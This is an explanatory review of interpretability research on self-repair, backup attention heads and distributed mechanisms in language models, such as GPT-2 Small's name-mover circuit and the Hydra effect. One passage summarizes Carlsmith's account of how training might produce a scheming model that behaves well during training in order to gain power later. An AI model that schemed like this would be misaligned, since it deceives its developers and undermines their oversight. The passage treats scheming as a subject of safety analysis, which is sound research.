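# Redundancy, self-repair and distributed implementation of behaviors in large language models

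## The question, and how researchers measure what a component does

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. To learn how it does this, researchers often disable one part of the network and measure how the prediction changes. It often changes less than they expect, because later parts of the network change their own output and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, but the term describes only the measured effect and doesn't imply a purpose.

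Self-repair raises the broader question of how the parts behind a behavior fit together. Some behaviors need parts that are useful only in combination. For example, after the sequence A B C A B, many models predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small model does this with two attention heads, units that move information from one place in the text to another. The earlier head marks each token (a word or piece of a word) with the identity of the token before it. The later head, known as an induction head, uses those marks to find the token that followed the first B. Neither head contributes to this prediction without the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides the mechanism into five computations in three interacting groups and attributes its abrupt appearance during training to the groups'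 interaction.

Recalling a fact can work differently. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined a small set of facts and found that several separate mechanisms each push the model toward the right answer. No single mechanism is enough to produce that answer, but the sum of their contributions is.

The difference matters during training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error on the current examples. A part that adds a little to the right answer reduces the error by itself, so training can build it first and add others later. When parts are useless apart, improving one reduces the error little or not at all until the others have begun to form, so training has to build them together.

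The same reasoning applies to what a model pursues or refuses to do. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks how training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. A network might store its goal separately from a general engine for pursuing goals. A tiny adjustment to the goal would then redirect the whole engine, and the benefit would show up in training immediately. Another network might be a tangle of heuristics, impulses and habits of attention, with no separate goal to adjust, and turning it into a schemer might take much more thorough reworking. Carlsmith leaves open which picture fits real networks. If a goal, whether developers want it or fear it, needs many parts that have no effect individually, training will have trouble reaching it in small steps. If the goal is a sum of partial tendencies that each earn some reward,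 training could drift into it one tendency at a time.

Experiments can directly show a similar limit in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its own actions. In the games of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a familiar key usually works, but sometimes a hammer is the better choice. Where the models already switched tools often enough, reinforcement learning closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy. Where they rarely switched, it reduced the starting model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. These results concern whole actions and apply to internal parts only by analogy, in that a half-built mechanism that never changes an action cannot earn reward for changing it.

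### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own stream. Each layer computes something from the streams and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers, unless something cancels it.

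Each layer usually contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention heads carry information between positions, as in the induction example. They work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons, whose outputs also add together. Barez and colleagues associate MLP layers mainly with transforming information and retrieving facts. A "component" here means anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behavior.

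At the last layer, the stream at any position is therefore a plain sum:

final stream = token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The final normalization divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. The network then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and a last function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually shift the logits to average zero before comparing them.

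### Direct effect and total effect

Because the final stream is a sum, researchers can measure how much each term contributes to the logit of the correct token. The only obstacle is normalization, whose divisor depends on all the terms, so researchers hold the divisor at its value in the intact run. The logit then splits into a constant and one contribution per component, called the component's direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the direct effect equivalently, in causal terms, as the change in the logit when researchers change one component's output and reset every other component to its value in the intact run.

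The direct effect misses whatever a component does through other components. In the induction example, the earlier head writes its useful output at an earlier position in the text, which has no direct path to the prediction, so that output affects the prediction only through the later head. The measure also becomes less reliable for components far from the output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, say this is why the compensating components in earlier studies are all in late layers.

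The total effect includes both routes. To find it, researchers replace the component's output (called ablation), let all later components respond, and measure how much the logit changes.

It is less simple than it sounds, because the network has no setting that means "absent". Something must go in the component's place, and three substitutes are common:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, with no special claim to be neutral.
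- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many texts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged over 20,000 samples. This keeps what the component always contributes and removes only what varies with the text.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component produced on a different text. Any single replacement can be misleading, so McGrath and colleagues drew on 15 alternative prompts.

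The choice of replacement method matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points when the experimenters removed the components they had identified as necessary for a prediction. When they instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampling. Zeros make the kept components look more sufficient than they are, because they also delete components that normally make the prediction less likely.

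No ablation method is right for every purpose. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation to find out what happens when a group of heads is completely off, after mean ablation had barely distinguished one group from another. Ahmad and colleagues criticize all three standard methods more generally. They studied pairs of true and false statements and defined an ablation's dose as the amount of the true-or-false signal it removes. With each method, the dose varies from pair to pair, and the experimenter does not choose it. Two studies that "remove" a component may therefore be doing rather different things to it.

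### Self-repair as a difference between two measurements

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers of the model they tested, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was one observation behind what they named the Hydra effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, as one ordinarily would. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit directly and also supplies information that lets a later component add another 0.1, ablating the head should lower that logit by about 0.6.

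Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the discrepancy into a number:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when researchers ablate a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect. Resample ablation usually brings the direct effect close to zero, so for a head with a direct effect of 0.5, ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing else in the network changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes later in the network have restored three fifths of what the head used to add.

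Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, made a similar calculation for a different kind of damage. They stored the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, at very low precision with deliberately poor calibration. This reduced the heads' direct contribution to the right answer's lead over a wrong one by 1.70 logits. The lead itself shrank by only 0.54 logits, so the rest of the network made up the other 1.16.

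The figure is the net effect of every change in the direct effects of later heads and MLP layers, together with any change in the final normalization, and some of these changes can add to the damage. A head that supplies useful information to other components may therefore trigger a large compensating response and still show little self-repair, because the loss of that information offsets the gain. The figure can also be negative. If the head used to lower the correct logit, a negative value indicates compensation. If the head used to raise it, Rushing and Nanda call a negative value downstream breakage, meaning that later components do worse because something they relied on is missing.

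A small total effect is therefore hard to interpret. If ablating a head barely moves the logit, the head may be unimportant, or it may be important and compensated for. A large direct effect with a small total effect points to compensation, but this comparison does not help with a backup component that is idle while the network is intact. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that such a component can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one, even to someone who knows its activity in the intact model, the output's sensitivity to it and the result of ablating it alone. The difference shows only when the experimenter ablates the backup after removing the components it backs up. The problem arises in practice in GPT-2 Small, where ablating three heads that help the model choose the right name reduces a margin of 2.57 by just 0.28.

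### Spare parts, shared work and separate learning

Discussions of redundancy often conflate three claims about a behavior, each of which can be true without the others: that the model has backup components for it, that many components contribute to it, and that the model could have learned those components independently during training.

A behavior is redundant if it survives the loss of a component it relies on because something else takes over. Self-repair is weaker evidence of redundancy than it first appears, because the logit can also recover without a substitute, for example through a change in the final normalization. Redundancy also makes circuits hard to identify. Barez and colleagues note that a proposed circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, partly because models have redundant pathways, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in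 a behavior.

A model's answer can survive the removal of one component without any backup, because several components share the work. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that take in both images and text, using pictures that contradict what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads push toward the learned answer. Ablating the whole group changes many of the model's answers, and in 85.5 percent of those examples, removing any single head does not change the answer. Removing one head still lowered the learned answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Each head was therefore doing part of the job, and the remaining heads kept the margin large enough to preserve the answer. Counting only changed answers would miss these contributions and make the heads look redundant. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

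Ablating a trained network gives only indirect evidence about whether training could have learned its parts independently. For example, a model might have two complete copies of the induction mechanism, so that either copy can fail without much harm. But the two heads within each copy are useless without each other, so training had to build at least one pair before the mechanism helped at all. Another model might have ten components that each add 0.3 to a logit, with nothing to replace any of them. Ablating any one of them lowers the logit by the full 0.3, with no self-repair, but training could have added the ten in any order.

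A model's ability to withstand damage does not show that its goals were easy for training to reach. Finding out whether they were requires evidence from training itself. This could come from copies of the network saved at different stages, or from experiments like those of Singh and colleagues, who held chosen parts of a small network fixed while it learned and observed how the other parts formed.

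## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small

The first known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by current standards. It is the only model with a documented list of backup heads, so researchers still use it to test methods for finding such heads in other models.

### The circuit

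*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object. It measures performance by the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

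One way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, cross out the one that occurs twice and give the remaining name. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do roughly this. They used a technique they call path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, but only along one route, such as the direct route to the logits or the route into a particular later head. They first identified the heads that most affect the logits directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back toward the input.

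The table lists the seven classes they found, with the Mary and John sentence as the example. "Head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they read | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", the first "John" | A mark that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", the first "John" | Where the name occurred before |
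| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", the word "went" | Where the name occurred before |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", the second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", mainly "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", mainly "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
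| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | At the final "to", "Mary", "John" or both | Little in the intact model; a higher logit for "Mary" when the name movers are gone |

Induction heads can continue a repeated sequence, but this circuit uses their output to mark the position of the earlier "John". The S-inhibition heads pass that position to the name movers, along with the identity of the repeated name. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered sentences. Reversing both signals changed the margin from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored "John". The position signal had more than twice the influence of the identity signal.

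The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this by computing from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative name movers do the reverse, lowering the scores of names that other heads already promote. Erramilli found in *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) that removing these two heads raises the margin by 2.27.

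### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Every class of heads in the circuit had several members, so they mean-ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not overlooked a fourth. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads supplying the name.

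They kept the eight strongest heads that did not already belong to another class, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, and two copy both names equally. The other two each attend mainly to one of the mentions of "John".

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with zero ablation and a single sentence template. They also measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin:

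| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The network lost a direct contribution of 2.52, but the margin fell by only 0.28. Self-repair therefore restored about 2.24, or nearly nine tenths of the loss. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, about half of that, and the contribution of the other 133 heads shifted by 1.16. Some of that shift comes from the two negative name movers, which have less to counteract once the name movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to those two heads.

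McDougall and colleagues also examined how losing the name movers affects the backups. They combined the weights that determine what a name mover writes with the weights that determine where a later head attends, and found that when a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend less to that name. Ablating the name movers removes this inhibition, so the backups attend to the name more and copy it more strongly. Part of the name movers' output raises the name's logit. Removing just that part from the backups' input changed the contribution of most of them very little, so the rest of the output must carry much of the inhibiting signal.

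Removing the backups along with the name movers shows how much the backups matter. In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing the eight backups from an otherwise intact model caused a loss of 0.30, about the same as removing the three name movers. Removing all eleven heads together caused a loss of 1.30, which is 2.2 times the sum of the two group losses and 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each head individually (0.67). Removing a random set of eleven heads produced no such excess.

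Erramilli found the same pattern with mean ablation on one template. Removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.46 and removing the backups caused a drop of 0.35, but removing both caused a drop of 1.87, more than their sum of 0.81. This greater-than-additive drop also appeared with zero ablation across eight variants of the prompt, so it does not depend on one choice of replacement value.

These eleven heads are only part of the mechanism. When Gong and colleagues removed all of them, the model still had a positive average margin and chose the right name in 71 percent of prompts.

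Compensation in this circuit is weaker at the earlier stages than at the last step, where contributions add up. Any late head can add to the logit of "Mary", whereas an S-inhibition head has to supply a signal that the name movers can use. Removing the S-inhibition heads caused a drop of 1.31 and removing the induction heads caused a drop of 1.34, both more than four times the drop from removing the name movers. Rushing and Nanda likewise report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. They suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or too complex, for several layers to perform in turn.

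### Finding heads that matter only after damage

Gong and colleagues' proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model uses a small constructed example. Let *q* be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are removed. Let *b* be 1 when the backup is active and 0 when it is ablated. Suppose that the support for the right answer is

support = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

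While the main heads are present, *q* is 1 and the support is 1 whatever the value of *b*. Ablating the backup or slightly changing *b* has no effect, because the multiplier on *b* is zero. An irrelevant head with the same activity would give the same readings. Once the main heads are removed, *q* is 0 and the support equals *b*, so it depends entirely on the backup.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every head twice. The experimenter has to say in advance which heads are the main ones. For the IOI circuit these are the three name movers, which leaves 141 candidates. The procedure is as follows:

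1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record the logits of every token in the vocabulary at the point where the name should appear.
2. Ablate each candidate head by itself and measure how far the logits move.
3. Ablate the three name movers together and record the logits again as a new baseline.
4. Keep the name movers ablated, ablate each candidate in addition, and measure how far the logits move from the new baseline.
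5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

The method measures how far the logits move by taking the variance of their changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A change that shifts all logits equally scores zero. The score does not depend on the correct answer, so it can detect heads that mostly affect other tokens.

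The researchers then checked how well the ranking recovers Wang and colleagues' eight backups. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction, since step 4 alone scored 0.758. Without the subtraction, heads that were important all along also rank high.

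However, only four of the method's top eight heads are on Wang and colleagues' list. Backups can also be identified from the intact model more accurately than the figure of 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96, but this works only if the researcher already knows what a name mover does. Both rankings succeed because the real backups, unlike the one in the proof, are not perfectly dormant.

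Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, as conditional co-ablation does, so testing the method against their list also risks circularity. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything, choosing heads that attend to the right name, have weights suited to copying it and contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list are also on the original. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model.

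The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any damage of similar size. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change in the output. With these sets in place of the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

This evidence does not prove that the backups' response preserves the answer. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the response accounts for part of the repair.

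The same test shows that other heads also contribute to repair. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing the top eight from the best standard attribution method caused a drop of 1.36, although none of them is a known backup head. Freezing a random set of eight caused an average drop of 0.27, with wide variation. The size of the drop therefore shows that a set of heads contributes to repair, but it does not identify the heads that took over the name movers' function.

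### Whether the backups are reserves

The word "backup" suggests a spare part that sits idle until something fails. Several findings count against that picture.

The eight backup heads already contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, and removing them lowers the margin by 0.30. They attend to the right name with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6, a typical example, attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.29 and adds 0.07 to the margin in the intact model. When the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

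Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the ablation. They are in layer 9, as are two of the name movers, and the third name mover is in layer 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and affect only later layers, so removing the name movers does not change what these two heads receive or write. Only the final normalization can alter their measured contribution.

The group as a whole also responds gradually. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured how much the model's margin fell when they also ablated a backup head. The average drop grew almost evenly, from 0.047 with the name movers at full strength to 0.104 with their output at zero, with no threshold at which the backups switched on.

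The name movers and backups also affect predictions in other texts. Wang and colleagues gave the model random sequences of tokens, each repeated once, and found that most of these heads raised the logit of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads moving names in general text. When they gave the backups the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names. They interpret this to mean that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually act on it first and remove it.

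In the constructed example, slightly changing a perfectly dormant backup has no effect on the output, so gradient descent would get no signal to build one for this task unless training sometimes disabled parts of the network. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened in GPT-2 Small through dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero. A head that already slightly raises the right name's score, and copies names in other texts, can improve predictions even when the network is intact. Training could have built such heads for that reason alone, and their ability to compensate for disabled heads could be a by-product.

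### Other circuits and models

Evidence from outside this group of heads is more modest. Gong and colleagues tested whether growth predicts repair after removing each of four groups: name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. They used three prompt formats for each group, twelve cases in all. In each case they removed the group, froze one remaining head at a time and recorded how much performance fell. They then compared these drops with growth scores measured on separate prompts.

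The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but it averaged only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The growth score helps identify which heads contribute to repair, but it only weakly predicts how much each one contributes.

They also tested eight other models from six families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that ranked highest for growth, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. In all eight models, the damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as great as with ten random heads.

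However, the best standard attribution method, which never removes the main heads, did about as well as conditional co-ablation on average. In three of the models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten that conditional co-ablation chose. The test also counts damage from removing heads that were already important in the intact model. So although it shows that other heads in these models support the same behavior, it does not establish that any of them become more important when the main heads are removed.

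## Compensation after removing whole layers or single heads

Researchers found the backup heads of GPT-2 Small in a single circuit, using a narrow family of sentences. Later experiments tested whether models also compensate when researchers remove parts without first working out what those parts do. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a larger model, and Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models running on ordinary text.

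### Removing one layer at a time

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, came to the subject while trying to automate ablation studies. Their model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers and belonged to DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, with the final fact missing. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball". On each prompt they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. The procedure was as follows:

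1. Run the intact model and record the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer on that logit.
2. Replace the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt, and let all later layers respond.
3. Record every layer's direct effect again, repeat with 15 replacement prompts in all, and average the results.
4. Do the same for each of the other layers.

An attention layer here means all the heads of one layer together. Results varied widely between individual replacements, but on average the replacements brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero.

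In one example, researchers ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then added much more to the top token's logit than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

The researchers had chosen such examples because the ablated layers mattered a great deal, so they next measured the response for every layer and every prompt. They defined the compensatory effect of an ablation as the sum of all downstream changes in direct effect:

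compensatory effect = total change in the direct effects of later attention layers + total change in the direct effects of later MLP layers

If the ablated layer is an attention layer, the MLP in the same block counts as a later layer because it runs afterwards. Unlike Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair, this sum has no separate term for the final normalization.

For each layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the layer's contribution on each prompt against the amount later layers made up after its removal, and fitted a straight line. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the line explained 92 percent of the variance. The slope of the line gives the fraction of the loss that later layers replaced. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation for those layers was only partial. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored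 about 70 percent of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that had added 2 logits would lower the final logit by about 0.6.

The relationship was weak for the earliest and latest layers. Ablating an early layer did great damage, but almost none of it came from losing that layer's direct effect, because early layers influence the prediction mainly through later ones. A very late layer has few layers after it that could respond.

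The source of the compensation also changed with depth. Changes in attention made up much more of the response after ablations in earlier layers. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 it was almost the whole response. Where compensation was most regular, most of it came from MLP layers that stopped subtracting, and hardly any came from another attention layer taking over.

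DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so compensation does not require it.

### Two functions with the same outcome

McGrath and colleagues used a small model to show how an ablation can leave the output unchanged for two different reasons. An input *u* sets the value of an early component *x*, so that *x* = *u* in the intact model. A later component *f* can respond to both, and the output is their sum:

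*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

Ablation sets *x* to zero. Two choices of *f* keep *y* the same:

- Erasure: *f* = −*x*
- Self-repair: *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise

The table works through both cases.

| | Intact *x* | Intact *f* | Intact *y* | Ablated *x* | Ablated *f* | Ablated *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | *u* | −*u* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | *u* | 0 | *u* | 0 | *u* | *u* |

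In both rows, the early component's contribution falls by *u* and the later component's rises by *u*, so the total effect on the output is zero and the compensatory effect is *u*. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by checking whether the later component cancels the early one in the intact model or does nothing there.

In the self-repair row, the output depends on *u*, and a second route can supply it. In the erasure row, *x* never affected the output, so there was nothing for a second route to replace. Rushing and Nanda's self-repair figure counts both rows, although only the self-repair row shows anything like redundancy.

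In practice, erasure is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which one component adds to a logit and a later component cancels 70 percent of that addition. Ablating the first component also ends the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 30 percent of the first component's direct effect. A restoration of 70 percent, like the one in the Chinchilla model, could therefore occur without any other component taking over the ablated one's function.

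The self-repair function is also cruder than anything the researchers observed because, taken literally, it switches on fully at the slightest disturbance. If *x* fell by a tenth, *f* would jump to *u* and the output would nearly double. A graded version, *f* = *u* − *x*, would keep the output at *u* whatever happened to *x*. This version is closer to the measurements, since McGrath and colleagues found that the effects in the Chinchilla model were approximately linear.

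### Single heads in ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a small part of the text a model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore used resample ablation on one head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training dataset. At every token they recorded the head's direct effect and the change in the logit of the token that came next in the text.

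For many heads, removal changed the logit less than the head's direct effect implied, averaged over the whole text. This was true even of some heads in the last layer. In Pythia-1B, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no later head or MLP can compensate for removing a head in the last layer, which leaves only the final normalization.

A head has most of its effect on a small share of tokens, and averaging over all tokens can hide that effect in noise. The researchers therefore also examined the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, in several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2 and in Llama-7B, using less text for some of the models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though the amount differed between heads in the same layer. The repair was usually incomplete, and ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable average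 loss.

Self-repair varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-410M, the researchers plotted four hand-picked heads on 5,000 tokens each. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount on any given token ranged from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For the other two heads, the direct effect did not clearly predict the change in the logit. One of these had large direct effects, which suggests that the network sometimes restores a head's contribution almost completely.

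McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar lack of correlation at many layers. Rushing and Nanda suspected this was because removing an entire layer was too disruptive, but the pattern persisted when they removed single heads. They conclude that no simple rule, such as "all late heads are 70 percent repaired", fits the data.

They also avoid giving an overall percentage, because the ratio of repair to direct effect becomes unstable when the direct effect is small. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit, and the logit rises by 0.2 when the head is ablated, self-repair is 0.21, or 2,100 percent of the head's contribution. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Restricting the analysis to the 2 percent of tokens where a head's direct effect is largest avoids much of this problem, but those tokens are not typical of the text.

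Ablation is still useful for finding circuits when repair is partial. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects seldom changes which ones stand out. Researchers are more likely to miss components whose effects are near the cut-off, or components in narrow tasks where repair may be complete.

Their informal remark that previous-token and induction heads seem to go unrepaired is harder to test with these methods. A previous-token head's useful output has no direct effect on the prediction, so ablating the head removes no direct effect to compare repair against. If another head supplied the same information, the logit would barely change, and the ablated head would look unimportant.

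Accuracy on whole tasks gives some support to the remark. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on tasks they had to learn from examples in the prompt. Llama3-70B averaged 81 percent accuracy when intact, 27 percent without its previous-token heads and 1 percent without its induction heads. Ablating random heads left it at 78 percent. In two smaller models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 27 and 30 percentage points, but removing either the previous-token heads or the induction heads lowered it much more.

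These experiments removed heads of each kind as a group, including any that could have compensated for one another. They show that the rest of the network cannot replace the group, but they do not show whether it can replace a single induction head.

### Newer and larger models

The most systematic recent test also uses the task of choosing between two names. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have damaged some more than others. With ten heads removed, for example, the lost direct contribution ranged from about 1.3 to 3.7 logits, so they adjusted the ablation in each model until the heads that retrieve the right name had lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured the right name's lead over the wrong one on 2,000 new prompts. The last column of the table is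 calculated from the other two.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Change in the lead | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

Compensation occurred at every model size in this family, but its strength varied widely. The three smaller models overcorrected slightly, so losing these heads increased their average lead. The three larger ones recovered less than half of the loss.

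Pythia-6.9B restored 32 percent and the similarly sized Chinchilla model about 70 percent, but the two figures come from different tests. McGrath and colleagues removed all the heads in one layer and measured a single logit on factual prompts, whereas Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads from across the network and measured the logit difference between two names. A percentage from one experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a model of the same size would do in another.

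The net response can also be smaller than the contribution of the heads that compensate. In Pythia-12B, changes in the remaining attention heads added only 0.07 logits to the right name's lead, but when the researchers froze 34 responding heads at their intact outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in other heads may partly cancel the helpful ones, but they did not test this. All 34 heads were needed to reach at least 90 percent of the positive attention response in Pythia-12B, whereas a single head was enough in Pythia-1B.

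Compensation also appears in models trained to follow instructions. Ahmad and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. As they weakened and then reversed the signal in those neurons, most of the later components they tracked shifted toward supporting the original verdict. The versions without instruction training responded in the same way.

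Newer models also show a form of cancellation when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, layers tend to write vectors that partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The reversal grows with the strength of the earlier layer's output, so removing a layer should also remove some of the reversal in the next one. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the compensation in GPT-2 Small.

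Evidence from still larger models is less direct. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped whole layers (both attention and MLP) of Llama 3.1 70B while it processed math problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later layers' outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though the second-half layers mattered just as much for the prediction. This suggests the later layers make largely independent contributions. However, the experiment measured only how much the outputs changed, not whether the changes helped or harmed the prediction, so it does not show how much the later layers compensated.

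### What a single next token leaves out

McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda both scored the damaged model one token at a time, on text it had not written. In a conversation, a model reads its own earlier words. A loss of 0.3 logits will usually leave its choice of word unchanged, but it can change the choice when two words are nearly tied, and the model then continues from a different word. Neither experiment let the damaged model continue writing, so they can't show whether such differences fade or accumulate.

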